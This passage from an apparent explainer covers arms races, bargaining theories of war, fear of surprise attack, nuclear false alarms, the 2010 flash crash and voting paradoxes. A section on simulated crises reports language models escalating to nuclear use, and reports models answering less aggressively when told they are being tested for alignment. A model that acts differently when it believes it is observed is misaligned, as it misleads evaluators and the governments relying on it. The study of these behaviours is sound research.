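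Frank's argument is strongest for things that matter only by comparison. A warmer house is useful in itself, so families who work longer hours to buy one gain something even if all their neighbours buy one too.

### Isn't the money somebody's income?

One objection to calling this spending wasteful is that every pound a rival spends goes to somebody. If two bidders in the dollar auction pay $2 between them for a dollar, they lose a dollar and the auctioneer gains it. This is a transfer that uses up nothing except some time. Much of what families pay in a bidding war for houses is also a transfer, to the sellers.

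Spending is wasteful when it uses up work or materials that could have made something useful. Suppose a trading firm pays an engineer £100,000 to cut its response time by a microsecond. She would otherwise have designed hospital equipment for £90,000, and her work there would have been worth what she was paid. She gains £10,000, which is a transfer from the firm. The other £90,000 is the value of the hospital work she gave up. If the faster response benefits nobody else, that £90,000 is wasted, even though she receives it as income. The waste would be smaller if she would otherwise have been out of work.

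Some contests also produce things that people want. Sheremeta notes that a planner who wants to discourage lobbying may want to encourage research races, because outsiders benefit from the discoveries. Aquilina and colleagues say that the move to electronic markets made trading cheaper overall, though they attribute some of the remaining cost to the race for speed.

A contest can be useful and wasteful at once. Suppose ten laboratories each spend 9 to win a patent worth 100, and the resulting drug is worth another 300 to patients beyond what they pay for it. After subtracting the 90 spent, the laboratories and patients together gain 310. But if one laboratory working alone would have found the drug just as soon, 81 of the 90 paid for duplicated work, and the patients would have been just as well off if the other nine laboratories had studied a different disease.

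## Why do states arm and fight when both would be better off not doing so?

A state can make its neighbours less safe without meaning to. No world government will protect it, so it buys weapons in case somebody attacks. Its neighbours can't be sure it will use them only in defence, so they buy more too. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

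*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy to protect its trade, but a navy strong enough to do that could also seize German ships and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but British leaders often forgot how exposed German trade was to the British navy.

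Officials sometimes described the dilemma clearly without seeing a way out. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would still have spent a good deal of money. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, so the memo doesn't show whether the two governments were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

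### When does one state's safety threaten another's?

The security dilemma is weaker when a state can survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small disturbances in Europe because the sea gave it time to respond to an aggressor. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and couldn't safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states. Jervis argued that the dilemma's strength also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can defend itself with weapons that are useless for attack.

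Suppose defence has the advantage, so a state can offset every $10 its rival spends on arms by spending $8. If the rival spends an extra $10, the state responds with $8, the rival responds with $6.40, and so on. The responses shrink, and the two states together spend an extra $50, including the first $10. But if attack has the advantage and it takes $12 to offset $10, the responses grow to $12, then $14.40, and keep growing.

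If some weapons are useful only for defence, peaceful states can buy those and recognise each other by what they buy. A fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour, but tanks can, even if a government bought them to repel an invasion. Jervis's nuclear example compared missiles on land with missiles on submarines. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so each side had a reason to respond when the other built more. Submarine missiles were poor weapons against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without making the other's submarines less safe.

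Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Arms races are likely, and so are wars that begin in a crisis | There is a dilemma, but peaceful states can often both be safe |
| **Weapons for attack and defence differ** | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Peaceful states are safest |

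He thought that most of history was closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 was more like the top left, because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been quick, with fairly light losses, and the leaders expected the next war to be similar. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had known this, each army could have rushed to its own trenches without alarming the others.

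Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war too, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fast-moving tanks. Because leaders misjudged the balance between offence and defence before both world wars, it is hard to predict what they will do from the balance itself. The theory also applies mainly to states that are content with what they have. Hitler's Germany wanted more, so reassuring it didn't help.

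### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had put this kind of spiral into equations before Herz named it. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two countries have. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. If *g* and *h* are positive, arms settle at a fixed level when *ab* is greater than *kl* and otherwise grow without limit.

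For example, suppose that both countries start with 50, that *a* and *b* are 0.5, and that *g* and *h* are 10. If they adjust their arms once a year, each has the following amount:

| Year | *k* and *l* are 0.4 | *k* and *l* are 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 65 |
| 10 | 83 | 289 |
| 20 | 94 | 909 |

Arms level off at 100 in the middle column, where the ratio of *k* to *a* is 0.8, but grow without limit in the right-hand column, where the ratio is 1.2. These ratios correspond to spending $8 and $12, respectively, to offset $10.

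Doubling the grievances *g* and *h* in the middle column would double the level at which arms settle, but would not make arms grow without limit. Goodwill can matter a great deal when reactions are strong, as in the right-hand column. If *g* and *h* were −10 there, two countries that started with 90 each would disarm completely, while two that started with 110 each would arm without limit.

Jervis says Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. No country can arm without limit, because it would run out of money. Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they didn't stop to think.

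### How a small risk can make everyone arm

Even governments that stop to think can end up in an arms race. Two governments that know they are in an assurance game should be able to agree not to arm, but Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a small doubt about the other side's preferences can prevent such an agreement.

Suppose two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth 1, minus the cost of the weapon, and the other loses 100. Each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80, and only that government knows it.

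A government whose cost is below 1 will build no matter what its rival does, but the chance of facing one is only 1.25 per cent. Any other government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. But a government that doesn't build has a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an average loss of 1.25. Building avoids that loss and also brings an average advantage of almost 1, so any government whose cost is below about 2.24 should build. This raises the chance of an armed rival to 2.8 per cent, which makes building worthwhile at any cost below 3.77, and so on. By the fifteenth step, even a government with a cost of 80 builds. Both governments then pay for weapons, though almost certainly each would have held back if it had been sure that the other would.

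Whether the chain reaches everyone depends on how costs vary. Baliga and Sjöström proved that it does if, for every possible cost *c*, the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, multiplied by the loss from being the only one without the weapon, is at least *c*. In the example, half of all governments have a cost of 40 or less, and half of the loss of 100 is 50, which is more than 40. But suppose that 99 per cent of governments had a cost above 60. The risk of facing one of the remaining 1 per cent unarmed would add only about 1 to their expected loss, which is too little to make them build. Both governments could then hold back, although everyone building would still be an equilibrium.

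Talking can break the chain, even if nothing forces governments to keep their word. This is surprising because every government wants its rival not to arm, and so has a reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which only governments with a fairly low cost of arming sound hostile. Those with the lowest cost want to arm against a rival that doesn't, so they sound friendly, like those with a high cost.

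If both sides sound hostile, neither builds, since each has learned that the other isn't a government that always builds. If only one sounds hostile, both build. If both sound friendly, those with high costs risk holding back, because the governments that would have been next in the chain have already revealed themselves by sounding hostile. When governments that always build are rare enough, such talk lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

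This depends on both sides reading the messages the same way, and there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores them. Friendly talk can also be a trick. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, and Hitler later broke the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk does not change the outcome.

### The bargain that a war destroys

The security dilemma is a better explanation of why states arm than of why they fight. Two armed countries can still negotiate, and war is expensive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what stopped them from making a deal both would have preferred.

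Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and a war would cost each side 10. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves B between 30 and 50, so both would prefer it to war. This bargaining range is 20 wide because the war would cost the two countries 20 in total.

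Even when one side is much stronger, there is still a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. If A were certain to win, war would leave it with 90 and B with −10, and both would do better if B handed over territory worth 95 instead. But Fearon's result assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling. A leader who preferred a small chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half might turn down every offer in the range.

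The Coase theorem in economics is a general version of this argument. It holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the outcome with the greatest total value. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, note that the theorem seems to rule out war only if nothing restricts payments between the two sides and both have complete information.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy city, seem impossible to divide. Fearon argued that countries can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns, and that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that both sides could do better by drawing lots than by fighting. If A had a 60 per cent chance of winning the territory in the draw, the draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 10 more for each than war. But the loser might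 reject the result and fight anyway.

### Why the bargain can fail

One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, A will want at least 70 and B at least 50, so no division of the 100 gives them both enough. They can't both be right about their chances, and they could find a deal if they compared what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither believes the other.

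Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than Russian leaders how much the Japanese army had improved. Fearon argues that they couldn't use this knowledge to avoid the war. The Russians had no reason to trust what Japan said about its own troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Ignorance of this kind is a less convincing explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know a lot about each other. Powell cites a count in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

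Bargains can also fail because of a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the deal to a war, but one of them, typically a country that is growing stronger, will later have a reason to break it.

Suppose the territory now produces 100 a year for two years. A has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps everything the territory produces from then on. If B attacks now, it gets 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 on average, and A gets 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 80 and A 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40.

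But A won't keep this deal. Next year, war would be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to A, so A will demand at least 70 of that year's 100 and leave B with 30 at most. Even if A gave B all 100 this year, B would get no more than 100 + 30 = 130, and it can get 150 by attacking. So B attacks, although neither side is mistaken about anything and A would promise to demand less next year if B could believe it.

Powell found that a war of this kind will occur if the value of war to the rising country grows by more than the two sides' combined cost of fighting. In the example, that value grows by 40, from 30 to 70, and the war costs 20 in total. If A's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, next year's war would be worth 40 to A. B could then get up to 160 by waiting, and a deal would be possible.

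Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War in a similar way. He thought the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it had made the war inevitable. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But leaders who start a war have an obvious reason to call it preventive, so it is hard to know how many really feared the future.

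The same problem can arise over land that gives its holder a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights. A state that gives up part of it becomes weaker, so its rival can then demand more. Bargains are also harder to keep when striking first gives a large advantage, because either side can gain from a surprise attack.

Powell describes another reason for war, the cost of keeping the peace. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, A and B might agree to divide it 60 to 40. If each must then spend 25 over the years to deter the other from attacking, A keeps 35 and B keeps 15. War would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B if the winner could disarm afterwards. Both countries would then prefer war to an armed peace, though they would prefer an unarmed peace to either.

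### Do arms races lead to war?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world spent $2,718 billion on its armed forces in 2024, about 2.5 per cent of global GDP. Adjusted for inflation, that was 9.4 per cent more than in 2023. The evidence on whether this kind of growth makes war more likely is not very good.

The political scientist Michael Wallace published the best-known figures on arms races and war in 1979. He looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. The two sides had been in an arms race in 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war. Only three of the other 71 disputes did.

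Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his cases. Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983 and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up ended in war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up. In 1997 Susan Sample found that build-ups did make a dispute more likely to end in war, but her later work found that the link was much weaker after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

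All these studies began with disputes, so their data would leave out any build-up that deterred a rival from starting one. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to avoid this problem by first listing arms races between rival states and then checking what followed. They found that both disputes and wars were more likely during a race.

Even this doesn't show that the weapons caused the wars. Countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm, so an arms race may be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war. Wars between major powers are also so rare that reclassifying a few cases can change the result.

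### Does anybody benefit?

The victor in a war often ends up better off than it would have been under a deal. The bargaining range contains deals that both sides prefer to the average result of a war, but the winner does better than the average. Suppose A and B fight over territory worth 100, at a cost of 10 each. If A wins, it ends up with 90, more than the 70 it could have got by negotiating, and B ends up with −10. Jervis notes that victory can be cheap and profitable when attack has the advantage, which makes it harder for states to cooperate.

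Leaders can take much of the credit and the spoils of a war, while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Fearon thinks this matters a great deal in practice, although he left it out of his model. If the leaders of A and B bear none of the costs of war, A's leader will refuse anything less than 60, and B's leader will refuse to give up more than 60. That leaves only one division that both would accept, and even that will fail if either leader gets something extra from fighting, such as a better chance of staying in office.

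Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli studied this kind of bias in 2007 by comparing a leader's potential gains and losses from war with those of the whole country. They found that if leaders are unbiased and treaties are enforceable, some payment from one country to the other can always prevent a war, but that no payment can if the bias is large enough. They also found that a country may benefit from having a biased leader, because its rival will pay more to avoid fighting him.

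Arms makers can profit without a war. If two fleets grow at the same rate and neither country becomes any safer, the shipyard owners still make money. Jervis says that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate.

Ordinary citizens may benefit too, if the weapons deter an attack. Baliga and Sjöström say that their model assumes wars come from distrust. Someone who thinks wars happen because aggressors are not deterred will recommend arming instead. Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had made security fairly cheap, since neither superpower could attack the other and survive. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

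But raising the losses from war doesn't always make it less likely. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found this in a simple bargaining game.

Whether an arms race leaves two countries worse off depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose each country spends 10 a year on arms, and a war would cost each of them 200. The arms are worth buying if they reduce the yearly chance of war by more than five percentage points. If they reduce it by less, or increase it, both countries would be better off without them.

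## Could automated or fast-reacting militaries start a war no government wanted?

In Fearon's account of war, at least one government decides that fighting is better than any deal it can get. A war could also start because each government fears an attack from the other and would rather strike first than wait for it. As in the security dilemma, neither side needs to want anything from the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the Rand Corporation, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood their situation could still be caught in a "multiplier", in which each side's fear of the other's fear makes an attack more likely.

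### How fear multiplies

In an example with invented numbers, two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis, and each thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the other will attack out of malice or madness. A country that waits and is attacked loses 100. One that strikes first loses less, because it destroys some of the other's missiles on the ground.

Each country watches the other for signs of an attack. Before a real attack, it sees a strong sign 50 per cent of the time and a weak sign 40 per cent. When no attack is coming, it sees a strong sign 1 per cent of the time and a weak sign 5 per cent, because exercises and faulty equipment can look like preparations.

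Suppose striking first does a country 15 per cent as much harm as being attacked. It should then strike when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 15 per cent. Suppose also that 10,000 crises would include 50 real attacks, 25 of them preceded by strong warning signs, and that strong signs would also appear in about 100 crises where no attack was coming. A strong sign then means a 20 per cent chance of attack, which is enough to justify striking. But the other country reasons the same way, so each must also fear that the other will strike because of a false alarm. This raises the overall chance of an attack from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. A strong sign now means a 43 per cent chance of attack and a weak sign 11 per cent. Because 11 per cent is still below the threshold, neither country strikes on a weak sign, and the chance of an attack rises no further.

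If striking first costs only 8, a weak sign is enough too, and the fear grows further:

| Loss from striking first | When each country strikes | Chance that the other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Only out of malice or madness | 0.5% |
| 15 | Also on a strong sign | 1.5% |
| 8 | Also on a weak sign | 6.5% |

In the last row, about one crisis in eight ends in war, compared with one in a hundred if neither side reacted to signs. War isn't certain, because a country that sees no sign puts the chance of attack at 0.7 per cent and waits.

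The first row is less safe than it looks. If each country expected the other to strike on a strong sign, that sign would mean a 43 per cent chance of attack. That chance would be high enough to justify the loss of 30 from striking, so each country would strike on a strong sign, as the other expected.

Governments can also change how sensitive their warning systems are. Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* points out that such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. More money can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, guarding against one usually makes the other more likely. A frightened government will prefer to risk mistaking seagulls for bombers, which gives its rival more reason to fear it.

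### Warning time and forces that can survive

More time to check makes false alarms less dangerous. Suppose one crisis in 100 produces a false alarm, and a second check exposes 99 out of 100 false alarms. A country that waits for the check will attack by mistake in only one crisis in 10,000. If missiles could arrive before the check is finished, the country may have to choose between acting on the first alarm and risking the loss of its own missiles.

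A government that expects little warning may also let commanders fire without asking permission. If ten commanders can each launch, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a crisis, the chance that at least one misreads it is almost 10 per cent. But delegation means that killing the leader won't prevent retaliation, so the other side has less reason to strike first. Letting a machine fire automatically involves the same trade-off.

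The danger is much smaller when both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because striking first then saves very little. If striking first means a loss of 95 in the example, no sign is strong enough to justify it, and a country can wait to see whether an alarm is real. *Air Force Magazine* called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when it introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

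Larger arsenals can be safer than small ones because more missiles survive a first strike. Schelling considered how many surviving missiles the victim would need to retaliate effectively. Suppose it needs 20, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides have 20 missiles, a surprise attack leaves the victim with about ten, too few to deter the attack. If both have 100, about 50 survive, which is more than the victim needs.

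### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it took six minutes to establish that satellites had not confirmed the attack. A technician had put a training tape into a working computer. The organisation's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radar sites saw no missiles either, and that officials were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

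Three more malfunctions followed within months, according to Kimball (2019). A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that on 6 June the computers produced almost the same false data as three days earlier, and some bomber crews started their engines. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that the defense secretary told President Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

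The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed this one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

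In both cases, people had a second source of information, a reason to doubt the first, and a few minutes to compare the two. There isn't always that much time. William Odom, a White House military aide, once took a call reporting a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. It was another false alarm, but he said it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts.

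### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have already triggered one another in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used a program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

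High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their total holdings. Other traders withdrew, and the E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering.

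At 2.45 pm the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the original seller kept selling until 2.51 pm. Some share prices stayed chaotic for longer. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Each trading program followed a rule that looked sensible on its own, and nobody had tested them all together. Armed forces could get into a similar loop. One country's automatic alert could trigger another's, and the first country might then take the second alert as confirmation of its fears.

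But no outside authority can stop two armies for five seconds or undo a missile strike, the way a financial exchange can halt all trading and cancel trades afterwards. Traders who stopped buying made the crash worse, whereas a country that stands its forces down usually gives its rival less reason to attack. Armies also don't fire missiles at each other thousands of times a day, so an unwanted reaction has fewer chances to start.

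### Crises played by language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models, the programs behind chatbots, acted as leaders of invented countries in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

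*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Neither side ever chose one of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

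Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only once by deliberate choice. Payne's rules made nuclear-level actions sometimes escalate by accident, and only the side responsible would know it was an accident. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and this rule turned them into a full-scale attack. This is close to a war that neither side wanted, but Payne chose the odds of an accident, so the result can't show how often real accidents would happen.

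The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory generally went to the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, mostly because it held back, but won three-quarters of the games that had one.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differed from those of Payne's games.

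*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, with about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though they threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts games instead of answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to it in almost half of the games.

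The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale of 0 to 100. Telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 21 to 7. A government could therefore test a model, find it cautious and get more aggressive advice from it later.

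None of this shows what a government would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that these games are evidence about language models, not about the people who would control a real nuclear war. They suspect that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats far more than accepting defeat. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. A model choosing from a list also faces no officials who might object to its advice.

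### Will people stay in control?

Commanders have good reason to keep control of their weapons, because a system that might start a war without orders threatens the government that owns it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

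Automation can also give people more time. If software had compared the satellite and radar data within seconds in 1979, officers might have recognised the false alarm before the command post took off. The five-second pause in 2010 was automatic too. A military system could hold a launch order until two independent sensors had detected an attack. But a government can accept that delay more easily if its weapons can survive an attack. A government that fears losing its missiles may instead use faster software to launch sooner.

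Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the principle.

These statements cover only who makes the final decision, so machines could supply the warning and the list of options. A president with five minutes to respond would still make the decision, but might have to base it on little besides a program's assessment.

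## Can voting produce a result that every voter wanted to avoid?

Voting lets people who disagree settle a question without fighting or trying to outspend each other. But voters still compete, and a vote can produce a result that all of them like less than another possible result.

People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem as proof of this, which is a mistake. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could turn its members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the whole group. In the standard version of his theorem, the method must meet four conditions:

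- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking always follows the same member's, meets all four conditions. A method that meets the first three is therefore either inconsistent or dictatorial. The theorem can't show that voting harms everyone, because the second condition already stops the group from ranking an option above one that everybody prefers.

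Majority rule can rank options inconsistently. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* uses Arrow's theorem to show more generally that no voting rule can be consistent for every set of rankings if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and respects unanimity. Some polls on Brexit suggest a real cycle, in which voters preferred a soft exit to remaining, remaining to a hard exit, and a hard exit to a soft one. Whichever option wins in such a cycle, a majority prefers another. But in the cycle of A, B and C, each option is somebody's favourite, so no result is bad for everyone.

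### A series of votes that ends badly for everyone

With four options, a cycle can lead to a worse result. Suppose a three-member council is choosing between a swimming pool (*x*), the same pool from a more expensive builder (*y*), a library (*a*) and a bus station (*b*).

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann** | Pool | Expensive pool | Bus station | Library |
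| **Ben** | Library | Pool | Expensive pool | Bus station |
| **Cat** | Bus station | Library | Pool | Expensive pool |

The council starts with the pool and votes on the alternatives one at a time. The library beats the pool, with votes from Ben and Cat. The bus station then beats the library, with votes from Ann and Cat. Finally, the expensive pool beats the bus station, with votes from Ann and Ben. The council has moved from *x* to *a* to *b* to *y* without ever voting directly between the two pools, and all three members prefer *x* to *y*.

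This couldn't have happened with only the two pools and the library. Anyone who prefers the expensive pool to the library also prefers the cheaper pool to the library. So if the expensive pool can beat the library, the cheaper pool would not have lost to it. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) put this kind of result first among the five paradoxes he examined.

The loss can be large. Suppose the three members have £30 each, and the chair, who has no vote, keeps any money that a proposal doesn't give to the members.

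| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Chair | Who votes for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | Ann and Cat |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | Ben and Cat |

Each proposal makes two members £1 richer, so it passes. After three votes, every member is at least £28 worse off than at the start, and the chair has almost all the money.

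McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a general version. In his model, options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to her own favourite. With three voters on a plane, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other unless the voters' favourites lie on a straight line. With more voters, the same holds unless their favourites happen to balance around a single point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and noted that an agenda can reach "even Pareto dominated points".

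The theorem shows that such a path exists, but a committee may never take it. When there are many voters with evenly spread favourites, each vote can move the result only slightly further from the centre, so reaching an extreme result requires a very long agenda. Somebody also has to put the right proposals in the right order, and the voters have to go along with it.

### Can rules or foresight prevent it?

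One safeguard is to end with a vote between the winning proposal and the status quo. Ann, Ben and Cat would then reject the third proposal and keep their £30 each. If members vote honestly in that last round, any proposal that passes makes a majority better off, so it can't leave everyone worse off, though it can still be worse than some other option.

Voters can also look ahead. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat know each other's rankings of the four building projects. In the last round, the expensive pool would beat the bus station but lose to the library. Voting for the bus station in the second round would therefore help the expensive pool win. Cat sees this and votes for the library, although the bus station is her favourite. The library wins, and since it is Ben's first choice, no other option is better for everyone.

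Miller showed in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that voters who look ahead always choose from the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat everything outside it. This doesn't rule out the expensive pool, because all four projects are in the top cycle here. Miller later found, as did the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, that under an agenda like the council's, such voters choose from a smaller set called the uncovered set.

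An option is covered if a second option beats it and also beats every option the first one beats. The cheaper pool covers the expensive one, because anyone who prefers the expensive pool to a third option also prefers the cheaper pool to that option. The same is true whenever everybody prefers one option to another, so the uncovered set never includes a dominated option.

Looking ahead can also stop voters from leaving a bad result. *Stability of Decision Systems* considers voters who refuse a change if a later majority could replace it with something worse for them. Such voters may keep the current result even though they would all prefer another option.

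Shepsle (1979) answered McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* by considering votes on one dimension at a time. Three flatmates who vote only on the heating will settle on the middle one's favourite temperature, because no other setting can beat it. Shepsle and Weingast later argued that other rules, such as letting committees decide which proposals reach a vote, also keep legislatures from cycling.

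But a stable result can still be bad for everyone. Suppose the three flatmates vote separately on the heating, the music and the lighting, with dials that run from 0 to 1. Each flatmate wants a different dial at 1 and the other two at 0, so they set every dial to 0 by two votes to one. If payoffs work as they did for the two flatmates in Dubey's example, each flatmate gets −1. With all three dials at one third, each would get about −0.67.

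### Deciding each question separately

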